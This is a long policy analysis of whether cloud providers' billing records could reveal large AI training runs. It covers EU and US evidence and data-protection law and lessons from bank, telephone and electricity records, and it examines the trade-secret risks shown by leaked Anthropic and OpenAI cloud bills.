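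A provider normally has 10 days to hand over the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for failing to comply. An authority that isn't ready to demand the data can order the provider to preserve it for 60 days, and can extend the order by 30 days.

The conditions for an order depend on the kind of data. Under Article 3, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, subscriber data covers a customer's identity, including "billing and payment data", and the type and duration of the service. Traffic data is other information that the provider's systems generate about use of the service, such as dates, times and durations.

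| | Subscriber data | Traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| Example from Kestrel's account | Company name, address, bank account | Log of when each machine ran |
| Who can issue or approve an order | A judge, court or public prosecutor | A judge or court |
| Which offences | Any | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others, such as certain cybercrimes |
| Must the authority notify the country where it sends the order? | No | Yes, unless the offence and the customer are both in its own country |

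It is unclear which category a count of chip-hours belongs in. An invoice is billing data in the ordinary sense, but the definition lists billing data among the details that identify a customer, and a record of machines starting and stopping looks more like traffic data. A careful prosecutor would therefore ask a judge to sign an order for the whole bill.

It is also unclear whether the regulation covers companies that rent out only processing power. It covers data processing services only if storage is "a defining component" of what the customer gets. Its recitals (the explanatory introduction) mention cloud hosting, and a lease like Kestrel's would normally include storage for training data and saved copies of the model. A provider whose customers kept all their files elsewhere could argue that the regulation doesn't apply to it.

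### Could a prosecutor find a lawful training run?

A prosecutor in Lyon who heard a rumour that Kestrel was training an enormous model could not check it by sending a production order to the provider's European office in Dublin. Orders are available only in criminal proceedings, and the recitals require a specific offence "that has already taken place". Nor could the prosecutor use an order to find out which of the provider's customers had used more than 7 million chip-hours, because an order has to name the user or account unless its only purpose is to identify the user. Even then, there must be an offence to investigate.

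Hiding the run from the Commission would probably not change this, because the Commission punishes failure to notify a model under the AI Act with an administrative fine, which is not a criminal matter. The e-Evidence Regulation does not change authorities' existing administrative powers or add new ones.

Suppose the prosecutor suspects that Kestrel's founders paid for the lease with the proceeds of a fraud. The prosecutor can order the provider to disclose Kestrel's name, address and bank account. An investigating judge can also order it to disclose the usage logs, because fraud carries up to five years in prison in France. By mid-April the investigators could have the March bill, showing about 21 million chip-hours since the lease began on 3 March. That is roughly 3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The investigators would have accidentally found computing use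 at three times the AI Act's threshold.

Authorities that discovered a training run this way could not use the same order to keep tracking it, because the order covers only data that the provider already holds when it arrives. Telling the Commission about the run might also be difficult, because according to the recitals, authorities should use personal data obtained this way only for criminal justice. The names on the account are personal data, though the number of chip-hours may not be.

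### What Kestrel has to tell the Commission

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Kestrel already plans to use about 10^26 operations when it signs the lease, so its deadline is 17 March. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, Kestrel's cloud provider would have had until 18 March to report the same lease to the US government.

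In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. One method in the guidelines calculates compute from chip-hours, so a developer that rents its chips would probably start with its own bill. The 30% margin is reasonable for Kestrel, which knows its number format and utilization, but would not be for its cloud provider.

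Kestrel also has to document the computing it used and how long training took. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request that documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, presumably including Kestrel's cloud invoices. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

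These powers apply to the "provider" of a model, which in the AI Act means the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Neither the act nor the guidelines gives the AI Office an equivalent power to demand a customer's records from the company that rented out the chips, so the office could not check directly whether Kestrel had left out an invoice. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that seems to meet the threshold, but only if the panel knows the model exists.

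The AI Act also applies mainly to models that developers place on the European market. A company that trained a model in France and used it only for its own research might not have to notify anyone. Cloud records would be most useful for detecting this kind of model, because no release would draw attention to it.

### Amendments and the proposed cloud law

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of the digital omnibus package, and the EU's legislators negotiated them in 2026. The proposal would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It would also have the AI Office supervise more of the products that developers build on their own models. It would not impose a reporting duty on cloud providers.

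Such a duty would fit more naturally in a law about cloud computing. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is mainly intended to get more data centres built and make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. It would have the Commission monitor the EU's total computing capacity and total customer demand, figures much like the anonymous statistics that Heim and colleagues suggested.

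The proposal would also let national authorities demand information from cloud providers and inspect their premises, but they would do so to check whether a provider is independent enough of foreign governments to serve the public sector. The Commission could also question providers to help it design the risk assessments that determine how much independence each public service needs. None of these powers appears to cover Kestrel's chip-hours.

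### Company records and personal data

Data protection law would not prevent the EU from adding a reporting duty for large customers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, and its recitals exclude data about companies, including their names and contact details. A record that Kestrel rented 30,000 chips for 100 days is therefore not personal data. The GDPR does protect other details in the same customer file, such as the founders' passports, the engineers' names and the internet addresses they logged in from. If the customer were a freelance programmer instead of a company, the whole bill would be personal data.

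The line between company data and personal data isn't always clear. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company can claim data protection rights if its official name identifies a person, as the name of a family firm might. The e-Evidence Regulation doesn't separate the two, because its recitals treat every category of data as containing personal data.

Most of the GDPR would not apply to reports on large training runs if lawmakers asked only for the company's name, the chip model and the hours used. Lawmakers could also require owners' home addresses and dates of birth, as Egan and Heim proposed. The GDPR allows a company to disclose personal data when EU or national law requires it, as long as that law is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A high compute threshold would help show that the law is proportionate, since it would limit the reports to a few dozen people at a handful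 of companies.

### American demands for records in Europe

The GDPR is a bigger obstacle to demands from outside the EU. The best-known dispute began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce the data they control wherever they keep it.

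The CLOUD Act extended American orders to data stored abroad but did not relax the Stored Communications Act's conditions for obtaining them. An American prosecutor is therefore no better able than a prosecutor in Lyon to discover a lawful training run.

Billing records may be easier for investigators to obtain than the emails Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had given investigators the account information it kept in the United States and contested only the demand for the emails. A provider with customers worldwide probably also keeps its account records at head office, so Kestrel could train its model in a Paris data centre and still have its billing records stored in Seattle.

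If the records are in Europe, complying with a foreign order may break EU law, while refusing may break the foreign country's law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order for personal data isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2019 that a provider could rarely rely on a CLOUD Act warrant alone to justify sending personal data to the United States. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives some protection to non-personal data, which should include Kestrel's chip-hours. Without an international agreement, a cloud provider may comply with a foreign demand for such data only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring the demand to be specific and allowing a court to review the provider's objections.

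The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American court to cancel a demand for data if complying would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but still had none by mid-2025. The procedure covers only the contents of a foreign customer's files, so a provider couldn't use it to challenge a demand for billing records.

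European orders to American providers cause fewer legal conflicts, at least for billing records, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't bar providers from giving them to foreign authorities. A provider that sees a conflict has 10 days to object to a European Production Order. If the authority wants to go ahead with the order, a court in its own country must review it and give particular weight to the interests that the foreign law protects, including national security.

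### European objections to American providers

The European Commission complains that three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market and are subject to foreign laws that can force them to hand over data. It also worries that a foreign government could make them cut off service. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. The director could not, but said no such transfer had ever happened.

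The proposed cloud law would set four levels of independence for providers that serve the public sector. At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider would have to prevent foreign access to customers' data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). An American company could hardly promise to avoid that exposure, because the November rule makes it check its customers for Chinese ownership. Level 3 would be open only to European-owned providers and those from countries the Commission has approved. The United States would probably not qualify, because an approved country can't have laws that compel providers to enforce its sanctions, unless European law also accepts those sanctions.

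The bill is still a proposal. Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. By contrast, Irion and Warso (2026) object in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. Private companies like Kestrel could still rent from any provider they liked.

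Foreign authorities could still obtain a customer's records if the customer chose a European provider. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police subscriber data that it held in Europe. OVHcloud argued that complying would break a 1968 French law that forbids companies from giving foreign authorities commercial information as evidence except through treaties.

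The same law could conflict with the American remote access rule. Suppose Plover, the Beijing developer's subsidiary, rents 1,000 H100s in Marseille from a French provider that does no business in the United States. The CLOUD Act probably doesn't apply to that provider, but the remote access rule does, because it covers American chips wherever they are. If BIS asks for Plover's bills, the provider risks prosecution in France by sending them, but may be unable to buy more American chips if it refuses. Plover's consent might not solve the problem, because the 1968 law protects French economic interests as well as the customer's.

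## Lessons from bank, telephone and electricity records

Governments have little experience searching cloud bills for AI training runs, but American authorities have long searched other companies' customer records for signs of wrongdoing. Banks send the Treasury millions of reports on their customers every year. Some phone companies used to give an intelligence agency records of nearly all their calls. The closest parallel to looking for customers who rent a lot of chips comes from Sacramento, where a power company gave police lists of homes that used a lot of electricity.

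### Bank reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments, American banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks odd. It must file a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, is an attempt to avoid the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about a suspicious activity report.

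A rule requiring cloud providers to report every customer who used more than a certain number of chip-hours would resemble the cash reports. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was closer to the suspicious activity reports, because providers would have had to judge what a customer's model might be able to do.

FinCEN received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement had used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The share actually viewed is higher, because some agencies download the reports in bulk and search them on their own systems.

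The evidence on whether suspicious activity reports help investigators is mixed. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them that had filed about 640,000 of these reports the year before. The median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. But investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. When GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 study, more than 70% said they had used bank reports in their investigations.

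There are so many cash reports partly because the $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s and has not risen with prices. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $70,000. A compute threshold could work even less well over time, because cheaper chips will bring more ordinary customers above it and better algorithms will let developers drop below it.

The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion a year on compliance. Much of the work was dismissing false alarms. Their staff reviewed roughly 16 million automated alerts, or 25 for each suspicious activity report they filed. Compliance is a heavier burden for small banks, taking about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest of the 11 banks GAO studied and less than 1% at the three largest. A narrow reporting rule for cloud computing would affect only big providers and a few of their customers, so cost is a weaker objection to it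 than to the banking rules.

#### Why banks report too much

A bank that misses a money launderer can face a large penalty. TD Bank, for example, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. But banks risk almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer, because federal law protects them from lawsuits and the customer never learns of the report. In the economist Előd Takáts's 2011 model of "crying wolf", when fines for missed cases are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that investigators can't pick out the serious ones.

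Cloud providers would have the same incentive to over-report. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that failed to report Kestrel's $216 million lease could have faced a penalty of up to $432 million, twice the lease's value. Its lawyers would probably have advised it to report any large foreign customer whose model was even slightly doubtful. A trigger based on chip-hours would allow much less of this precautionary reporting.

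#### Customers who split their deposits

Splitting cash deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file on those above $10,000 is a crime even if the money is legal. The Internal Revenue Service used to seize money based on deposit patterns alone. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money was lawful in about nine out of ten where its source was clear. Some of the owners were small businesses with ordinary reasons for their deposits. Congress restricted the seizures in 2019.

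A developer may also have an ordinary reason to split a training run among cloud providers. A law could punish developers for hiding a reportable run without treating the use of several providers as evidence of guilt.

### Telephone records under Section 215

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court ordered phone companies to hand over the numbers, times and lengths of calls, though not what people said. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

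The agency kept the records for five years. An analyst had to start from a phone number with a suspected link to a terrorist group, and could then examine numbers up to three steps away. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, calculated that if every phone had 75 contacts, a single search would take in more than 420,000 numbers.

In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. Three of the board's five members recommended ending the program, and the other two disagreed.

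The government had argued that every call record was relevant because investigators might need any of them later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument in *ACLU v. Clapper*, holding that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the program violated the Fourth Amendment. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies. The government now had to give the companies a specific search term, such as a phone number, and could get records only up to two steps away from that term.

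Under the new system, the NSA still received more than 534 million call records in 2017, from orders covering just 40 targets. The next year it deleted everything it had collected under the system, because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to have. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. According to the oversight board, the system had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have.

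#### What carries over to cloud bills

After *Clapper*, a regulator that wanted every cloud customer's bill could hardly rely on a general power to demand relevant records and would need a law that clearly authorised bulk access. The 2015 reform also supports leaving the records with the provider and having it search them, as a standing report would require.

The failure of the phone program is weak evidence that cloud bills would be useless. A list of calls doesn't show that anyone is a terrorist, so analysts had to start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts, most of them innocent. The chip-hours on a cloud bill are a direct, if rough, measure of what the regulator wants to find. Cloud bills also don't link one customer to another, so a search of them should not grow as the phone searches did. It could if officials also asked for every company that had exchanged data with a flagged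 customer.

The board asked how often officials learned something new and important from the records, and that is still a good test for a reporting rule. The largest developers are already well known, so the rule's value would depend on the smaller ones it revealed, and there may be only a few of those each year.

### Electricity records in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District is a public utility that serves about 650,000 customers. For roughly a decade, it searched customer records to help police find houses where people grew cannabis illegally. Police suspected most of the households they investigated this way only because they used a lot of electricity, without a report or other evidence against them.

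The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes how the program worked in its last years. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police department asked the utility for customers in particular zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in a month. The utility sent back names, addresses and usage, and the employee removed homes outside the city. The utility then looked for customers whose use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, as lamps in indoor cannabis farms do. Officers received only this final list. They generally sent a warning letter to households that had used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours, and investigated those that had used more.

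#### A falling threshold

Police lowered the threshold several times. It was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers sued the utility and the city. A table of requests in EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) shows that police were typically asking for customers who used more than 5,000 in 2015 and more than 3,000 by late 2019. In 2016 one officer told the utility that a threshold below 5,000 would be fine if it still almost guaranteed finding a cannabis farm. In 2019 a utility employee sent police four addresses in one zip code and commented that this was "scraping the bottom of the barrel".

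The City of Sacramento explains that growers had adopted more efficient equipment and were using less power. As a result, the threshold for electricity use fell into the range of ordinary households. One of the utility's own analysts admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours at home in a month. Better algorithms create the same pressure to lower compute thresholds.

#### How many customers the utility flagged

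EFF says the utility passed on more than 33,000 tips about high-usage households, though some households were probably the subject of more than one tip. The utility's lists were often long until it checked them for patterns. In September 2020 it sent police 2,619 addresses. The police employee narrowed these to 970, and the utility then reviewed them again and narrowed them to 76. In October 2023 the pattern check reduced a list of 4,800 customers to four.

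The city defended the program as effective. Its police obtained 575 search warrants between 2018 and 2023 in cases that started with the utility's data, and it says 97% of them led officers to illegal cannabis. But elsewhere in the same document, the city gives almost the same figure for the share of cannabis investigations that started with the data, so it is unclear what the 97% measures. Even if nearly every warrant succeeded, that would not show that the original lists were accurate, because officers investigated further before they went to a judge.

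Heavy electricity use had many innocent causes. Analysts at the utility acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or simply a large house could explain it. Police often found fish tanks, medical devices and people mining cryptocurrency, according to the magazine Reason. The utility labeled one address on an April 2021 list "bit coin?". A meter reading doesn't show whether a room is full of lamps or computers, and a cloud bill has much the same weakness.

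Alfonso Nguyen was one of the people wrongly suspected. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, he describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. During the first, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside to search the house without a warrant. During the second, deputies told him the utility had reported high electricity use, called him a liar when he denied growing cannabis, and threatened to arrest him. EFF attributes his high use to a spinal injury.

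#### The ruling

Nguyen and another resident won part of their case in November 2025. EFF quotes the court's reasoning that regular requests for the records of whole zip codes, without any report or other evidence of a crime, are "not an ongoing investigation". The court therefore found that the utility had broken a California law that protects customers' electricity data. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) followed on 8 January and ordered the utility to stop using the law's exception for ongoing investigations to give police customers' data by zip code unless there was an actual ongoing investigation. The court rejected the claims against the city and the claim that the searches violated the state constitution.

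In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), the utility SMUD argued that state law required it to share the data when police asked, that it owned the data, and that customers had consented. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the court did not accept these defences, and the program has ended.

The ruling interprets a state law about electricity, so it doesn't bind a court deciding a dispute over cloud records. But the Stored Communications Act also requires an ongoing criminal investigation before a court can order a provider to hand over detailed usage records. The Sacramento plaintiffs cited cases under that act, though the city replied that those cases don't define an investigation. A federal judge might well agree with the Sacramento court that looking through everyone's records for possible suspects isn't an investigation.

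#### Homes and companies

Some of the harm in Sacramento is less likely with AI chips. Nguyen was a private person at home, and households there had no practical alternative to the utility. A customer that rents thousands of chips is nearly always a company, and its provider can ask what the chips are for before anyone calls the authorities. There are also far fewer customers. A search for large training runs might find a few dozen in a provider's records, and an official could telephone them all in a week.

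The pattern check has a close equivalent in workload classification. It removed nearly all the names on the October 2023 list, but to do it the utility had to analyse people's hourly electricity use, which can reveal when they sleep or go away. Telemetry could likewise clear many cloud customers of suspicion, but it would involve a closer look at their work.

The lawsuit also accused the utility and police of targeting Asian residents. EFF says that one analyst called a home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", and that police sent warning letters only in English and Chinese. SMUD denies that it edited lists to leave only Asian-sounding names, and says the plaintiffs had largely abandoned the discrimination claim. The judgment doesn't settle whether the targeting occurred. The allegation matters for cloud computing because several American rules and proposals call for providers to identify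 Chinese ownership, and staff who are short of time may rely on a founder's name instead of checking the company register.

### False alarms at a low and a high threshold

Suppose, using invented figures, that the law requires developers to declare any training run above 10^25 operations, and that three developers are each hiding one. Two of them rent all their chips from a single provider. The third splits its run among providers so that none supplies more than 2 million chip-hours. Officials are considering whether providers should report every customer who uses more than 700,000 chip-hours in a year, or only those who use more than 7 million. These thresholds equal about 80 and 800 chips running all the time.

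| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours a year at one provider | 700,000 | 7 million |
| Customers reported | 3,000 | 60 |
| Hidden runs among them | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 2,997 | 58 |
| False alarms for each hidden run | 999 | 29 |
| Officials' time at 20 hours a report | 60,000 hours | 1,200 hours |

The 20-hour figure comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate. At that rate, the low threshold would keep about 30 officials busy all year, while the high threshold would require less than one full-time official. The low threshold would reveal one more hidden run, but it would also add 2,939 innocent customers to the government's files.

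Even at the high threshold, 97% of the reports are false alarms because hidden runs are so rare, and changing the threshold would do little to lower that share. If a customer had already declared a run, officials could clear the report without contacting them. A phone call to each of the others would do little harm, but 58 mistaken account closures or criminal investigations would be far too many.

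The share of useful reports also depends on what officials are looking for. If they want to know about every large training run, declared or not, and 40 of the 60 customers have one, two thirds of the reports are useful. A reporting rule therefore works much better as a register of large developers than as a way to find developers who hide their runs.

Defensive reporting would weaken the advantage of the high threshold. A provider afraid of a penalty might report customers that had reached only half the threshold, or count a group of loosely connected companies as one customer. The law could discourage this by protecting providers from penalties if they correctly followed a set formula for adding up chip-hours.

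### Later uses of the records

Other agencies may use a collection of records for purposes unrelated to its original one. In Sacramento, the requests in EFF's table came from the city's police, two neighbouring police departments and the county sheriff. In 2015, officers in the suburb of Elk Grove requested a list of homes above 5,000 kilowatt-hours on a form whose file name referred to power theft. A sheriff's gang unit asked for lists the following year.

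Tax officials might want to use cloud records to compare a company's chip-hours with the research costs it claimed, and an immigration agency might be interested in foreign engineers named in the access logs. Some of these uses may be reasonable, but lawmakers who approved a rule about AI safety would not have considered them.

Legal limits on how agencies use records work only if someone enforces them. In 2009 the NSA admitted to the secret court that for almost three years it had compared new phone records every day with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, though only about 2,000 of the numbers met the court's standard of suspicion. Secrecy rules can fail too. A Treasury employee gave more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports to BuzzFeed News, which published stories based on them in 2020.

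Outsiders need records of the disclosures to find such problems. According to EFF, the Sacramento utility kept few of its communications with police, so the plaintiffs' lawyers had to subpoena other local agencies and read nearly 100,000 pages to work out what it had shared. They spent more than four years on the case. A cloud reporting law could spare customers that work by requiring providers to log every report and the receiving agency to log every search, and by letting an independent auditor read both logs.

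## Effects on competition and trade secrets

A rival who saw a developer's cloud bills could learn roughly how much it spends on computing, when that spending jumps and which supplier it would struggle to leave. Critics of reporting duties worry that a government collection of such figures would leak, or that providers would misuse the data they gathered for it. Some bills have already leaked without any reporting duty, so researchers can check how much they revealed.

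### Leaked bills from Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025 the newsletter writer Ed Zitron published Anthropic's monthly payments to AWS from January 2024 through September 2025 in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. He gave totals of $1.36 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which match the sums of the monthly figures. Zitron got the figures from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the billing and published no invoices. The article contains no response from Anthropic or Amazon.

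| Month in 2025 | AWS bill ($ million) | Change from previous month | Anthropic's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 188.5 | +12.4 | |
| February | 181.2 | −7.3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a preview of the coding tool Claude Code (24 February) |
| March | 240.3 | +59.1 | |
| April | 221.6 | −18.7 | |
| May | 286.7 | +65.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (22 May) |
| June | 321.4 | +34.7 | |
| July | 323.2 | +1.8 | |
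| August | 383.7 | +60.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September | 518.9 | +135.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |

Zitron links the March increase to the release of Sonnet 3.7 and suggests that final training for the Claude 4 models explains the May increase. At Heron's rate of $3 per chip-hour, an extra $65 million would pay for about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible for a large training run. The same money could also pay for answering many users' questions, and the bills don't separate training from inference. They cover everything Anthropic bought from AWS, including storage and databases.

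Monthly bills would not have helped a rival predict these releases. The March increase came after Sonnet 3.7's release, and the May bill closed nine days after the Claude 4 launch. Daily usage records might have given several weeks' warning, so they are much more commercially sensitive than monthly totals.

The bills were also a poor guide to Anthropic's margins. Zitron estimated that the company had spent slightly more on AWS than it earned in those nine months, and found no evidence of a path to profit except large price rises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 for a planned share offering, allows a partial check. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025. Zitron's figures put the AWS bill at about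 1.25 times revenue for the same period. These figures are compatible because Anthropic also rented from Google, and Zitron had no data on that spending.

A year later, compute and infrastructure costs were only 55% of revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had already committed to buy. A competitor that had based its plans on the leaked bills would have badly underestimated the company.

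Zitron also obtained bills for Cursor, a coding company that was Anthropic's largest customer. Cursor's AWS spending rose from $6.2 million in May 2025 to $12.7 million in June. Zitron thinks this happened because Anthropic had just changed its prices while launching a competing product, but admits having no proof. A supplier negotiating with Cursor that summer would have found it useful to know how fast its costs were rising.

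In November 2025 a second article by Zitron, *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI had spent $3.77 billion on inference through Microsoft's cloud in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, which Zitron had consulted before publishing.

The documents also listed $865.9 million that Microsoft had received in those nine months under a deal giving it 20% of OpenAI's revenue. That implies revenue of at least $4.33 billion, although OpenAI had reportedly earned about that much in the first six months alone. The likely explanation, according to The Decoder, is that the leaked figures understate OpenAI's revenue because they subtract money Microsoft pays back to OpenAI.

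The documents gave no figure for training, so they can't be used to estimate the size of any run. But they listed inference separately, which suggests that at least one of the two companies accounts for training and inference separately. This would make sense because Microsoft's credits reportedly cover much of the cost of training, while OpenAI pays for inference mostly in cash. If other large contracts work the same way, some invoices may be better evidence of a job's purpose than chip-hours are.

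#### What companies now disclose themselves

Much of this information becomes public when a company sells shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version of the filing commits Anthropic to pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Of this, $121.3 billion goes to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anyone can now see how heavily Anthropic depends on each company.

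A supplier's filings can also expose its customers. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a filing by SpaceX, xAI's owner, revealed a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. Suppliers can depend on their customers as well. In *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*, Zitron calculates that OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in its 2026 financial year, more than 7% of the total.

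For the largest developers, a report of total yearly computing would reveal little that investors don't already know. The timing of individual runs and the split between research and serving customers are still secret. A private start-up like Heron makes no public financial filings, and a competitor could learn most of what there is to know about its research budget from a single bill.

### Providers that compete with their customers

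Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, own stakes in some of them and sell AI models of their own. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini. Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper by April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Zitron's *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI in February 2026.

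The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, investigated partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in 2024. It ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over contracts and internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

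The staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies confidential information about the developers' finances, customers and future needs. At least one provider received weekly revenue figures, and at least one contract required the exchange of financial and performance data. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for seeing what infrastructure AI would need in later years. Such information helps a company decide where to build data centres and what chips to design.

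Cloud companies got access to their partners' models and development methods as well as financial information, and in at least one partnership the two sides exchanged employees. One company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was good enough to compete. A document also mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

The FTC staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or that competition had suffered. They looked at only three partnerships, using information the companies provided up to September 2024, and said that a proper competition analysis would need evidence from other companies. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear how much weight the report would carry under the Trump administration.

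A provider that has invested in a partner has some reason to treat it well. Amazon would lose a great deal if it used Anthropic's records to ruin Anthropic. Heron has no such protection, and its provider might own part of a competitor. Switching providers is also slow. The FTC staff cite changes to OpenAI's public code which suggest that OpenAI was still moving its services to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies announced their 2019 partnership.

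### What a reporting duty would add

If a rule required providers to report only each large customer's name, chip models and chip-hours, they would learn almost nothing new, since they already need this information for billing. The FTC staff similarly note that a provider selling a developer's models on its own cloud platform needs to know those sales for billing, but might not see the developer's revenue elsewhere without a partnership. Most of the sensitive information that worried the staff came from partnership contracts, and a reporting duty would neither create nor remove that information.

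A law that requires cloud providers to find out what their customers are doing could give them commercially useful information that billing records don't contain. Suppose Heron, an AI developer, rents chips from a provider that has its own AI model. The provider knows from the bill that Heron has 8,192 chips in Oregon. If a law then requires the provider to classify large jobs and ask customers about their plans, it could also learn that Heron began a long training run on 3 March and expects to have a model for writing software ready in June. The provider's product team could use those facts to bring forward its own release or offer discounts to software companies in May.

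Providers often already classify workloads to improve their services, so the classifier may be a smaller change than it seems. A compulsory declaration would be worse for Heron, because it can reveal plans that measuring the chips would not. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal went furthest in this direction, because it would have required providers to collect details of a customer's training practices and security breaches.

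A reporting duty limited to rented chips would also affect competing developers unequally. Suppliers would report on OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google, which trains on its own chips, would not have to report its own training runs. Google could even have to report on Anthropic as one of its suppliers. The law therefore needs to cover companies' internal use of chips, as Heim and colleagues recommend, both to keep competition fair and to find large runs.

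### Nvidia's customer lists

Cloud companies also face demands for customer information from their chip supplier. The technology news site The Information reported in November 2026 that Nvidia now allocates chips to neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) only after they hand over a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

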